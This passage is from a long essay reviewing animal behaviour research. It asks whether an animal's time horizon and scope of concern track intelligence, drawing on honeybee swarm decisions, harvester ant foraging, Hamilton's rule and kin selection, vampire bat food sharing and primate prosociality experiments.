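Doctor and colleagues say behaviour needs only to correct itself, as a thermostat does, to have a goal. By that standard, the young starling's wintering grounds and the monarch's forest in Mexico may not count as goals, because the animals correct their heading but not their position. But a squirrel's body corrects its weight towards a target that helps it months later, and periodical cicadas make up for large differences in growth to emerge together. If we count only outcomes that an animal's behaviour or development corrects towards, we exclude some of the awkward cases but keep the cicadas, which have the longest reach.

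If these outcomes are goals, reach in time does not track intelligence. A cicada nymph's horizon would be 17 years, yet no one has suggested that cicadas solve unfamiliar problems better than ravens or chimpanzees, whose demonstrated horizons are less than a day. Such long-range timing is widespread. Sota lists beetles with life cycles of three to five years, a millipede with an eight-year cycle, and bamboos, which have no brains but flower at long, regular intervals.

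If they are not goals, defenders of the claim need a test that distinguishes acting on a representation of the future from responding at the right time. The tests available so far have shown much shorter horizons. Even the adult starlings' success in the displacement test shows only that they can steer towards a remembered place over a few weeks. They may have no expectation of what the winter there will be like.

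Such a test would also have to avoid assuming the answer. The natural way to detect a represented goal is to disturb an animal and see whether it reaches the same outcome another way, but Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence in almost the same terms. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing flexibility in one activity, such as navigation, and measuring intelligence in unrelated tasks. Adult starlings would then count as flexible in navigation because they correct their route, but researchers would still need to test whether they are good at solving other problems.

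## How do insect colonies with small-brained members meet long-term needs?

Many ants and bees work towards outcomes that come after they have died, whereas a periodical cicada that waits 17 years underground lives to breed at the end. A honeybee colony in a cold climate may eat 20 kilograms or more of honey over the winter, most of which its workers make in spring and summer. A summer worker lives for about six weeks, so the bees that fill the combs in June do not live to eat from them in January.

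Leafcutter ants feed their colony with a fungus they grow underground on pieces of leaf. A mature nest can hold several million ants and last for more than ten years. A young queen who leaves to found her own nest takes a pellet of the fungus with her, so the crop can outlive the colony that grew it. Red harvester ant workers, which gather seeds in the deserts of the American Southwest, live for only a year. Their colonies live for 20 to 30 years with a single queen and store seeds for many months, according to Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*.

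A harvester ant's brain weighs roughly a tenth of a milligram, yet its colony stores food that will feed the next generation of workers. If the individual ant is planning for that generation, then reach has little to do with intelligence. But the planner might instead be the colony, or there might be no planner. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how colonies function.

### Choosing a home for the winter

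Among colony decisions, biologists understand especially well how a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site. In late spring or early summer, the queen leaves the hive with about half of the workers, and they cluster on a nearby branch. Several hundred of the oldest bees then search for a hollow to live in, while thousands of others stay still and save energy.

Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006) report in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* that bees prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres with a small entrance, several metres above the ground. The size matters for winter because 20 kilograms of honey take up about 14 litres, which would nearly fill a 15-litre cavity. A scout that favours a larger cavity is serving a need that will arise about six months later, after her own death.

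A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance. She runs forward while shaking her body, circles back and repeats this circuit many times. The angle of the run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. A scout may dance 100 circuits or more on her first return from an excellent site, but fewer for a mediocre one. A better site therefore attracts more recruits, who inspect it and may dance for it themselves. In one swarm that Seeley's team filmed in 1997, scouts reported 11 sites over three days. No site dominated the first half of the dancing, but in the last few hours every dance was for the same one.

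To test whether swarms choose well, the team took them to Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and so no natural nest holes. Each swarm could choose among four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. Nearly all the swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first.

Scouts also suppress dances for rival sites. A scout butts a dancer with her head and gives a short buzz called a stop signal, and a dancer that receives several of these usually stops dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) gave two swarms a choice between two identical boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and 24 from scouts marked at their own.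 After the choice, scouts signalled dancers for either box, which shut down dancing in general.

A mathematical model shows why stop signals help when two sites are equally good. Let x and y be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and u the share that is uncommitted. In the two-site case of the model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*:

rate of change of x = γu + ρux − αx − βxy

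Uncommitted scouts find the site by themselves (γu) or follow a dance to it (ρux). Committed scouts lose interest (αx) or stop after signals from the rival group (βxy). The equation for y is the same with x and y exchanged, and subtracting one from the other gives:

rate of change of (x − y) = (ρu − α)(x − y)

A small lead grows only if ρu is greater than α. If the two groups are tied, each with a share s, and neither is growing, the first equation equals zero, which gives ρu − α = (βs² − γu) ÷ s. The tie therefore breaks if stop signals remove scouts from each site faster than independent discovery adds them. Without stop signals, β is zero, so any small lead shrinks and the swarm stays divided.

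The swarm also needs some way to end the search. Seeley, Visscher and Passino suspected that scouts respond to a quorum, a large enough crowd at one site, rather than to agreement among all the dancers, since swarms sometimes take off while bees are still dancing for two sites. They tested this by putting five good boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. Swarms took off an average of 442 minutes after finding the five boxes, compared with 196 minutes when the site had a single box. Preparations for flight usually began once about 15 bees were at one box together. Scouts then returned and pressed against their swarm-mates while vibrating their wing muscles, which stimulated them to warm up for the flight.

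The five-box result also shows that the swarm's choice depends little on any bee understanding the situation. With five excellent homes available, the swarm took longer to move because the crowd that normally signals a good home had not formed. No bee has to count the votes, compare the sites or think about winter.

### Restraint in a drought

A harvester ant loses water while it searches for seeds in the sun, and the colony gets water back from the fat in the seeds. On a dry day, foragers lose a lot of water to bring in food. Deborah Gordon, a biologist at Stanford University, reported in 2013 that colonies that foraged less in dry conditions had left more offspring colonies than those that kept foraging.

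Measuring that success took decades of records. As Gordon (2016) explains in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, her team followed about 300 colonies and used genetic markers to identify which ones each queen's daughters had founded. The count covers only daughters because each queen mates with many males and the team did not trace the males' offspring. Colonies seem to inherit their way of regulating foraging, so natural selection could favour restraint.

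The restraint comes from simple responses by individual ants. A forager that has returned with a seed waits just inside the nest and is more likely to go out again if it often meets other foragers bringing food. When seeds are plentiful, ants return quickly, so more of them go out. An ant can judge the humidity outside only by going there, and its experience on one trip affects whether it makes another. Gordon and colleagues add that workers from the restrained colonies tolerate water stress less well than other workers. These ants may stay in simply because they dry out sooner, and this saves the colony water.

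Later observations show that some colonies repeat this restraint from year to year. Of 93 colonies that the team watched in at least two years, 38% cut their foraging by at least a fifth on dry days in most years, while 24% did so rarely or never. The ants responded to how dry a day was for that year rather than to a fixed humidity, so the same humidity could reduce foraging in one year but not in another.

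The benefit of foraging less on dry days depends on conditions that the ants do not appear to anticipate, so their restraint seems different from that of an animal that gives up food now for something better later. Gordon found this benefit early in a drought that has since become much worse. As food becomes scarcer, a restrained colony may fail to store enough, especially if its neighbours keep foraging on dry days.

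### One ant against a colony

Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested colonies and single workers of *Temnothorax* ants on the same problems. These ants are tiny, and a whole colony can live in a rock crevice or a hollow acorn and will readily move to a better nest. In one experiment, they offered either two nests or eight, half of them good and half poor. Single ants chose worse when there were eight, while colonies did about as well as with two.

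Another experiment looked for decoy effects, in which adding an inferior third option changes a preference between the first two. Suppose one nest is darker and the other has a safer, narrower entrance. A third nest, as dark as the first but with a much wider entrance, should not make the first more attractive. Such decoys swayed single ants but not colonies. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises these results and adds that colonies did better than single ants at a difficult perceptual task but worse at an easy one. One likely reason they did worse is that recruitment can commit a colony to a nest that its scouts happened to favour early on.

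Colonies may avoid overload because each ant deals with only a small part of the problem. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) shows that a colony can choose well even if no ant compares two nests. Each scout recruits others to a nest if it meets her standard, and otherwise keeps searching. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that colonies seem immune to both overload and irrational choice, although individual ants can compare nests.

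Comparing a single ant with a colony is somewhat unfair, because a worker rarely has to choose a nest alone. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* makes this point about its own tests of isolated workers. An isolated ant may fail partly because its situation is unusual. Still, the colonies' success does not depend on that comparison, and it is good evidence that a group can solve a problem more consistently than its members can.

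### Do social insects have bigger brains?

The social brain hypothesis holds that keeping track of companions favours larger brains. Monkey and ape species that live in larger groups tend to devote more of the brain to the neocortex. If working for many others required intelligence, one might expect a similar pattern in insects, particularly in the mushroom bodies, the brain regions that specialise in learning and memory.

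Wasps show the opposite pattern. O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed cognition and social brains*, compared 29 species and found that the input regions of the mushroom bodies were relatively smaller in social species than in solitary ones, and that colony size made no difference among the social species. They suggest that a social wasp can rely on information from its nestmates instead of working everything out for itself.

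In a 2011 study, Sarah Farris and Susanne Schulmeister examined 22 species from across the group that includes ants, bees, wasps and sawflies. They found that the large, elaborate mushroom bodies of ants, bees and wasps first appeared in parasitic ancestors, which laid their eggs in or on other insects, about 90 million years before any of their descendants formed colonies. Social life therefore cannot explain the origin of these mushroom bodies. Farris and Schulmeister propose that finding hidden hosts favoured better learning, including memory for places. The same abilities would later help a wasp or bee return to its nest, so good learning may have made social life easier to evolve.

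The most recent comparison, *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, October 2026), covers 11 species that all eat mainly seeds, which makes it easier to separate the effects of social life from those of diet. Species with larger colonies had larger brains, but only because their workers were larger. Colony size was unrelated to brain mass as a share of body mass (p = 0.62) and to the energy the brain used (p = 0.46).

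Larger ants have relatively smaller brains anyway, which could hide a modest effect of colony size, and eleven species are too few to rule out such an effect. But the energy result needed no correction for body size, and it provides no evidence that workers in large colonies face greater mental demands.

Other groups are less consistent. Perl and colleagues cite studies in which social life or larger colonies went with larger brains in some bees and ants, but with smaller brains in certain fungus-growing ants. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* describes one way to reconcile such findings. In a small society, each female may have to found a nest, guard it and deal with rivals, which demands more of her brain. In a large society, workers specialise and each needs fewer skills. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured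 the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, support the second part of this explanation. But an explanation that allows brains to grow and then shrink fits almost any result. It also does not fit the wasps well, because brain investment did not differ between social species with small and large colonies.

Brain measurements are only a rough guide to intelligence, especially across insects, but they don't support the idea that working for more individuals generally requires a more capable brain.

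### The colony as an agent

Perhaps a colony's reach should be compared with the intelligence of the whole colony, not that of a single worker. Gordon and colleagues point out that a colony functions as a reproductive individual. It produces young queens and males, which mate and found new colonies, and selection acts on how well it does so.

Levin's own framework favours the colony reading. *Cognition spaces*, which he wrote with Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), defines agency as a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its environment so that it maintains itself as an organised entity. The formal version is:

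agency = |∂J/∂π|

Here π is the system's policy for choosing actions, and J is the system's expected distance from breakdown, added up over a period T. Agency is high when survival depends heavily on what the system does. A harvester colony plausibly has high agency, because how it forages affects how much food and water it has. But whoever applies the formula chooses T, so a high score over 20 years would not show that the colony anticipates anything 20 years away.

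The house-hunting experiments give the colony reading some support, since colonies solve certain problems better than their members do. But nest choice alone is too narrow a test of general intelligence, and the evidence comes largely from *Temnothorax*, not from the leafcutters and harvester ants whose gardens and stores last so long. Researchers could score a colony's search for a nest with Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency. To test Levin's claim, they would then have to compare many species to see whether colonies with longer reach search more efficiently in unrelated tasks. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

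The other reading is that colonies meet distant needs without any agent caring about the outcome. Colonies with suitable habits survived more often, and their descendants have the same habits. The known mechanisms fit this reading better for distant outcomes. While a swarm is choosing a nest site, the number of scouts at each site reflects the site's quality, and support can shift when a scout finds a better one. This resembles a represented goal with a horizon of hours or days. Nothing comparable in the swarm is known to represent the coming winter. A colony may therefore be an agent in the short term, while its habits also serve teleonomic goals years away.

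Treating the colony as the agent also changes what counts as concern for others. If the worker is the agent, she has a tiny brain but works for thousands of others, which is a clear exception to Levin's claim unless only concern that the animal mentally represents counts. If the colony is the agent, a worker feeding a larva is closer to a body repairing its own tissue, so the colony has a long time horizon but looks after only itself.

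### Where a colony's concern stops

Ants recognise nestmates mainly by smell. Members of a colony share a blend of waxy chemicals on the surface of their bodies, and workers learn this blend early in life. An ant that smells wrong may be bitten, stung or dragged away. Pavement ants from neighbouring colonies fight in their thousands on open ground, and honeybees rob weaker hives of their honey. Harvester ant colonies compete for land where they gather seeds, and each morning a few patrolling ants set the directions for the day's foraging, apparently in response to meetings with neighbours.

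A worker's loyalty depends on this learned smell, which other species can exploit. Slave-making ants steal pupae from the nests of related species. The captives emerge in the raiders' nest, learn its smell and feed the raiders' young. They work as hard as they would have in their home nest, even though the raiders' colony harms their relatives.

Argentine ants extend this kind of recognition across very large groups. In their native South America, they form groups of nests that tolerate one another and fight neighbouring groups. People carried the ants to other continents, where some groups grew into enormous supercolonies. Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller reported in 2002 that one supercolony stretched about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe, from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from its distant nests accepted one another but fought to the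 death when the researchers put them with ants from a second, Catalan supercolony.

The size of that supercolony is a misleading measure of an ant's concern. It would imply a wider reach than most human communities have, but an ant in Italy does nothing for an ant in Spain. It feeds and defends the ants it meets, and would treat a Spanish ant as a nestmate if they met. The number of individuals an ant will tolerate has grown enormously since its ancestors left South America, and nobody has suggested that the ants became more intelligent. Biologists disagree about whether the introduced ants lost much of the variety in their smells or whether selection favoured colonies that stopped fighting, but either change would let ants tolerate more individuals without any new ability to solve problems.

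## Does relatedness set the limit on whom animals help?

In most ant species, the nestmates that a worker feeds and defends are also her family. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton explained that animals so often help family because a gene that makes an animal help others can spread if those others tend to carry copies of it. His theory also predicts how much an animal should give up for each kind of relative, and so how far its concern should extend.

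### Hamilton's rule

Suppose a gene makes an animal help another, so that the helper has c fewer offspring and the recipient has b more. A share p of the population carries the gene. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each offspring inherits the gene from a single parent.

The helper's lost offspring would all have carried the gene, compared with a share p of offspring in general. Losing them therefore lowers the gene's frequency in proportion to c(1 − p). The recipient may have the gene too. Relatedness, r, is the genetic similarity of two individuals above the population average, so the chance that the recipient carries the gene is r + (1 − r)p. That is r(1 − p) above the average, and the recipient's extra offspring raise the gene's frequency in proportion to br(1 − p). Adding the two effects gives:

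change in the gene's frequency ∝ (1 − p)(rb − c)

Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when rb > c. Biologists call this process kin selection. An animal's inclusive fitness effect is the sum of its effects on its own and its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness.

Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1/32 for second cousins. If a rescue allows the rescued animal to raise four more offspring, selection favours it when the helper loses, on average, fewer than two offspring of its own to save a full sibling, half an offspring to save a first cousin or an eighth of an offspring to save a second cousin. For a helper that can expect to raise five more offspring, those limits correspond to a risk of death of 40%, 10% and 2.5%. Benefits to several relatives add up, however, so a warning that helps 16 second cousins counts as much as one that gives the same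 help to a single full sibling.

Hamilton's rule has no term for intelligence. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that the rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve even in populations of robots. But intelligence could affect the quantities in the rule. An animal that can tell a cousin from a stranger can direct its help to the cousin. One that can judge who needs help most gets a larger b for the same c. Better judgement would not necessarily widen an animal's scope of concern, since it might also stop the animal from helping strangers by mistake.

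### Alarm calls, orphans and helpers

Belding's ground squirrels give a loud call when a weasel or coyote approaches. For *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (1977), Sherman and his assistants watched marked squirrels in a Californian mountain meadow for three summers and saw 102 encounters with predators. Calling was risky; predators stalked or chased 13% of callers but 5% of silent squirrels.

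Daughters settle near their birthplace and sons move away, so females usually have relatives nearby and males do not. At least one animal called on 40 of 47 occasions when only females were present, compared with 4 of 22 when only males were present. Females without young to protect also called. Breeding females with a living mother or sister but no living descendants called on 13 of 18 occasions, while those with no known living relatives called on 3 of 17. These samples are small, and in another of Sherman's comparisons, breeding females without relatives called on 14 of 19 occasions.

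The pattern does not hold for every species that gives alarm calls. Among yellow-bellied marmots, mothers whose pups have just come above ground call the most, and an animal's total relatedness to its neighbours does not predict how often it calls.

North American red squirrels live alone on separate territories, so they rarely have a chance to help one another. In 2010 Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues reported five cases in which a female had adopted an orphan. All five orphans were her relatives, and orphans without related neighbours were never adopted. In every case, the orphan's estimated gain in survival, multiplied by its relatedness to the female, exceeded the estimated loss to her own litter (rb > c). Five adoptions are very few, but if females adopted any orphan nearby, some would probably have adopted unrelated ones.

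Long-tailed tits are small European songbirds. Most of their nests fail, and a pair that loses its brood late in the season may help feed another pair's chicks. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams used records from a valley in Sheffield, England, to estimate every term in Hamilton's rule (*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, 2014). They counted only sons, because most daughters leave the area.

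One helper raises each male fledgling's chance of joining the breeding population by about 6.2 percentage points. With 8.9 fledglings in a brood, 53% of them male, that comes to 0.292 extra sons. Helpers are related to the brood by 0.16 on average, so:

benefit through the brood = 0.16 × 0.292 ≈ 0.0467

Helpers also make it easier for the father to survive, which adds 0.0012 and brings the total to 0.0479. Helping lowers the helper's own chance of surviving to the next year by an estimated 23 percentage points. A surviving male produces 0.26 breeding sons a year on average, related to him by 0.48:

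cost = 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.48 ≈ 0.0287

The benefit is about 67% greater than the cost, but both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the number of extra sons runs from 0.11 to 0.53, and at the lower end the total benefit would be only 0.019, less than the cost. Birds that helped survived better than birds that had the chance to help and did not, but the helpers seemed to be in better condition, so Hatchwell and colleagues had to infer the survival cost by estimating how well the helpers would have survived without helping.

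Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, collected 12 field studies that measured r, b and c or gave enough data to calculate them. In ten, helping reduced the number of offspring that helpers had themselves. Hamilton's rule held in five of these ten, including studies of wild turkeys and white-fronted bee-eaters. In three others, it held only in some years or group sizes. In one, helping made no difference to the gene's success, and in the last, a study of workers in a social bee, the rule failed. The researchers who studied that bee suggested that queens were manipulating the workers.

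Relatedness may make help worthwhile, but the mixed cases show that much also depends on b and c. For example, paper wasps gained from joining another female's nest in one year but not in a drought year, when shared nests did poorly.

### How animals recognise relatives

The animals in these studies can't identify their relatives directly, so they have to rely on cues that usually go with kinship. The simplest cue is place. Many birds feed any chick in their nest, even a cuckoo's. Place may also matter to ground squirrels. Females passing through Sherman's study area gave alarm calls on 9 of 49 occasions, compared with 64 of 168 for residents. Females with living relatives seemed to call about as readily when those relatives were absent as when they were present, so they probably weren't checking who would hear the warning.

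Another cue is shared upbringing. Long-tailed tits learn their family's calls while they are young, and later prefer to help birds whose calls they know. They also feed a brood more often the more closely related it is to them, though nobody knows how they tell degrees of kinship apart.

Smell can help an animal recognize relatives it has never met. In an experiment reported in 1982, Warren Holmes and Sherman moved newborn ground squirrels between mothers. Squirrels that grew up together rarely fought, whether or not they were related. But among females that grew up apart, sisters fought less than unrelated females did. The females may have compared a stranger's smell with their own or with that of the squirrels they grew up with.

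Mistakes help show which cue an animal is using. Eastern grey kangaroos sometimes end up with another female's young in their pouch. *Adoption in Eastern Grey Kangaroos* found this in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for adoption in red squirrels. The mothers were not closely related to the young they adopted, adoption did not improve the young's survival, and it happened more often when kangaroos were crowded. The mothers had probably just failed to recognise their own offspring.

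Many long-tailed tits also help birds that are not relatives. Hatchwell and colleagues point out that this does not refute kin selection, because selection acts on the average result of a habit. A tit that helped only when certain of kinship would waste less effort on non-relatives but would also fail to help some relatives. The tit's preference for familiar calls may reflect a represented goal, but at most the limited one of feeding familiar birds. Spreading its genes is a teleonomic goal, and nothing suggests that the tit has any idea of it.

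Familiarity within the family seems to matter a great deal even among chimpanzees, which can solve many kinds of problem. They sometimes adopt unrelated orphans, but Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues (2014), in *'Adoption' by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees*, found that orphans usually stay with an older sibling from the same mother if they have one.

### Why a worker might raise sisters

The most extreme helpers are the workers of eusocial species, which live in colonies where some members reproduce and others mostly work for them. In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so a male has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to every daughter. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they get from their father and, on average, half of those they get from their mother. This makes their relatedness 3/4, compared with 1/2 between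 a mother and her daughter.

Most researchers have given up the idea, once held by Hamilton's followers, that the way sex is determined in ants, bees and wasps explains why eusociality is so common among them. A worker's relatedness is 3/4 to her full sisters but only 1/4 to her brothers, so if she raises equal numbers of each, the average is 1/2, the same as for her own offspring. Termites, mole rats and some shrimps are also eusocial without this system of sex determination.

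The number of males a queen mates with seems to matter more. If she mates with n males that father equal shares of her daughters, two sisters have the same father with probability 1/n, and:

relatedness between sisters = 1/4 + 1/(2n)

average relatedness to brothers and sisters = 1/4 + 1/(4n)

With one father, a worker's average relatedness to her siblings is 1/2. A sibling is then worth as much to her genetically as one of her own offspring, so she does better by staying if she can raise slightly more siblings there than offspring alone. With two fathers, the average falls to 3/8, and she must raise a third more siblings than offspring to break even. With ten fathers, she must raise about 80% more.

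Eusociality should therefore have evolved where females mated only once. Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues tested this in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality* (2008), using mating records for 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants. They mapped the records onto an evolutionary tree to infer how the ancestors most likely mated. Ancestral females mated only once in all eight lineages they could test, each of which had become eusocial independently.

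Honeybee queens now mate with many males, so most of a worker's sisters are only half-sisters. Hughes and colleagues found more than two effective matings per female only in lineages whose workers could no longer mate. Those workers could not leave to found a normal colony of their own, so a fall in relatedness did not break up the colony.

The data cannot show whether single mating came before eusociality or evolved at the same time. Single mating is not enough to produce eusociality, since many solitary insects mate only once. But the result is hard to explain if relatedness made no difference. It also fits the evidence from wasp and ant brains, which suggests that working for a large colony does not require greater intelligence. A change in a queen's mating habits alters the value of helping without changing what her daughters can learn or understand.

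### The dispute over kin selection

Edward O. Wilson, an ant expert who had done much to make kin selection famous, later rejected it as the explanation for eusociality. In *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010), he and two mathematical biologists criticized the theory as a whole, arguing that inclusive fitness works only under special conditions, such as when the effects of helping simply add up. Even then, they argued, it adds nothing because it gives the same answer as ordinary models of natural selection.

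They also proposed that eusociality arose instead from nests that took a lot of work to build, were easy to defend and were close to food. Offspring that stayed in such a nest formed a colony of relatives, so close relatedness was a consequence of eusociality. They supported this by noting that about 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their close relatives determine sex the same way ants do, yet none of them is eusocial.

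In *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), more than 130 biologists replied that the critics had misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence (recounted in Birch and Okasha, 2015). The nest explanation is compatible with Hamilton's rule, because a safe nest raises b and lowers c. Queller, Rong and Liao made much the same point in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015). They also reported that the critics now said they had never meant that relatedness was unimportant, so by then the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to.

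The mathematical disagreement is more stubborn. Suppose help costs the helper 1 offspring and gives its partner 2, and r is 1/4. Then rb is 0.5, and helping should not spread. Now suppose two animals that help each other both gain 1 extra offspring, perhaps because two guards can repel a predator that one cannot. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability 1/4 + (3/4)p, so the condition becomes:

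0.5 + 1/4 + (3/4)p > 1

Helping now spreads only if more than a third of the population already helps. The original rule, with b fixed at 2 and c at 1, does not predict this threshold.

Defenders of the rule can redefine b and c as the averages that best fit the actual changes in reproduction. The rule then always holds, but b and c change as helping becomes more common. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* notes that the two sides disagree partly because they define costs and benefits differently. In 2025 the economist Matthijs van Veelen, a longtime critic of the theory, suggested a way to resolve the dispute in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*. He derived a family of rules, with extra terms for effects that don't simply add up, and proposed using ordinary statistics to choose among them. One of the paper's reviewers thought it might be "a big step towards reconciliation".

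Van Veelen's criticism of the field tests seems too severe. He argues that all 12 studies in Bourke's review treated the rule as something that could fail, although under the averaging definition it cannot. But Bourke describes b and c as differences between an animal's reproduction with and without the help, and van Veelen agrees that the rule can fail if researchers define them by such a comparison. The studies are still useful evidence that many helpers benefit their relatives enough to make up for what they lose.

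Biologists still disagree about inclusive fitness, now mostly over how to account for the effects of helping. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an animal raises thanks to help from others. Wild and West replied in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (November 2026) that this counts some offspring twice, and would predict that altruism between full siblings spreads whenever b > c, instead of when b/2 > c. The evidence that relatedness affects who helps whom is much stronger than the evidence that any one simple formula covers every case.

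### Blood for a hungry neighbour

Kin selection does not explain all help, because animals sometimes help non-relatives that may later help them. If each act of help lowers the giver's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, and the recipient returns the help with probability w, the first helper gains on average from a single exchange when wb > c. Here w replaces relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Unlike help to kin, this help benefits the helper itself, but only later, so reciprocity connects an animal's scope of concern with its time horizon.

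The best-known example of animals helping non-relatives is the common vampire bat, which lives on blood and can starve after two or three nights without a meal. In 1984 Gerald Wilkinson reported that well-fed bats regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates. Some recipients were relatives, so critics suggested that bats fed non-relatives by mistake or because hungry bats pestered them.

In a study published in 2013, Gerald Carter and Wilkinson tested these explanations in a captive colony where the bats were equally familiar with one another. Over two years they kept 20 bats from feeding, one at a time, and returned each to the group. Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, which suggests they weren't giving in to pestering. About 64% of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. The amount of food a bat had received from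 another was 8.5 times better than relatedness at predicting how much it gave that bat.

Bats might match giving to receiving without remembering any particular meal. Pairs that shared food also groomed each other, and a bat might feed a companion because of that bond. The bond can still help a bat get food later. In a 2015 study, Carter and Wilkinson removed close relatives that had been feeding certain females. Females that had previously fed more unrelated bats had a smaller drop in the food they received.

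Bats can also form these bonds with strangers. Carter and colleagues (2020) housed females from distant sites together. Some of the strangers began by grooming each other, and grooming increased before they first shared food. Grooming takes little effort, so a bat may be able to find out whether a new partner responds before it gives up part of a meal. *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat* describes an even more demanding kind of help. After a captive female died, her unrelated grooming and food-sharing partner nursed her pup.

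A vampire bat's brain weighs about a gram, so feeding non-relatives evidently does not require a brain like an ape's. The bats do need to recognise individuals and respond to how each has treated them, which may limit how many partners they can have. But a bat that feeds a neighbour tonight and receives a meal weeks later need not have foreseen that meal. Its bonds, like a jay's urge to store food, could bring benefits much later without the animal anticipating them.

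## Does helping others go with intelligence or with shared care of young?

Vampire bats have one-gram brains and feed unrelated neighbours, but a single species can't show whether more intelligent animals generally help more. Researchers have therefore tried to measure prosociality (acting to benefit another at little or no gain to oneself) in the same way in many species. If scope of concern tracks intelligence, apes should help more readily than small monkeys. The rival cooperative breeding hypothesis predicts the most help in species with extensive allomaternal care (care of young by group members other than the mother). The usual example is marmosets, small South American monkeys that live in family groups whose members all carry the infants and share food with them.

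### Two tests of helping

In the prosocial choice task, an animal chooses between two options that give it the same amount of food, but only one also feeds a partner in the next compartment. The animal chooses by pulling one of two trays or handing a person one of two kinds of token. Researchers count the animal as prosocial if it picks the generous option more often when a partner is present than when the next compartment is empty.

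An animal can pass this test without caring whether its partner eats. Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016), in *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, point out that a companion's presence alone can make animals more active around food. A better control keeps the partner in view but out of reach of the food, and they knew of only two studies that had used it. Chimpanzees chose the generous option equally often whether or not the partner could get the food, while dogs gave food more often when a familiar dog could get it. An animal may also pull the nearest tray because it likes to sit beside a friend, or repeat an action that earned it food during training.

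Animals may also fail to feed a partner because they do not understand the apparatus. When chimpanzees in one experiment could go and eat the partner's share themselves, they chose the tray that delivered it in only 58% of trials. A chimpanzee that does not deliver food to a partner is therefore not necessarily refusing to help.

The group service test is simpler. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) used it in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation* for the largest comparison of helping in primates. The animals stay in their home cage with their group. A board outside the wire has a handle at one end and a bowl of food at the other, more than two arm's lengths away. Pulling the handle brings the bowl within reach of the others, but the board slides back as soon as the puller lets go. The puller can therefore feed a companion or do nothing, and it has only one piece of food to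 track.

The animals first learn to get food for themselves from a bowl near the handle. Five test sessions of 70 regular trials each then alternate with five control sessions of the same length, in which the far bowl is empty. A group's score is the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which one animal delivers food to another. By then, an animal that pulled in the hope of eating has had 210 test trials to learn that it won't. The score counts only animals that pull significantly more when there is food to deliver.

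Groups that still deliver a lot of food go on to a final phase, in which a mesh blocks every animal from reaching the far bowl. Animals that pull because they can't resist the sight of food should carry on, while those that pull to feed others should gradually stop. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues repeat the objection that this phase always came last, so the animals might have pulled less because they had lost interest.

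### Fifteen primate species

Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 species, including lemurs and humans (three groups of kindergarten children aged four to seven). They used phylogenetic regressions to see which of eight traits best predicted a species' score, with brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability. To measure social tolerance, they offered each group pieces of food that any member could take and recorded how evenly the members shared them.

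The table compares the traits by AICc, a measure of fit adjusted for small samples. The best model has a gap of zero, and a larger gap means a worse fit.

| Trait | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
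| Groups that split and rejoin | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

By the usual rule, a model with a gap of Δ has e^(−Δ/2) times the support of the best model. For the brain-size model with humans excluded, that is e^(−9.95), or about 1 in 21,000. That figure is too extreme to take literally with only 14 species, but allomaternal care was clearly the better predictor.

Among the nonhuman primates, species with larger brains delivered slightly less food. This relationship was no longer significant once the model included allomaternal care, probably because marmosets and tamarins, which share the most childcare, also have very small brains. A marmoset's brain is about a fiftieth the size of a chimpanzee's. A group of lion tamarins delivered food in 98.6% of trials in its last regular session, compared with 12% for chimpanzees over their last two.

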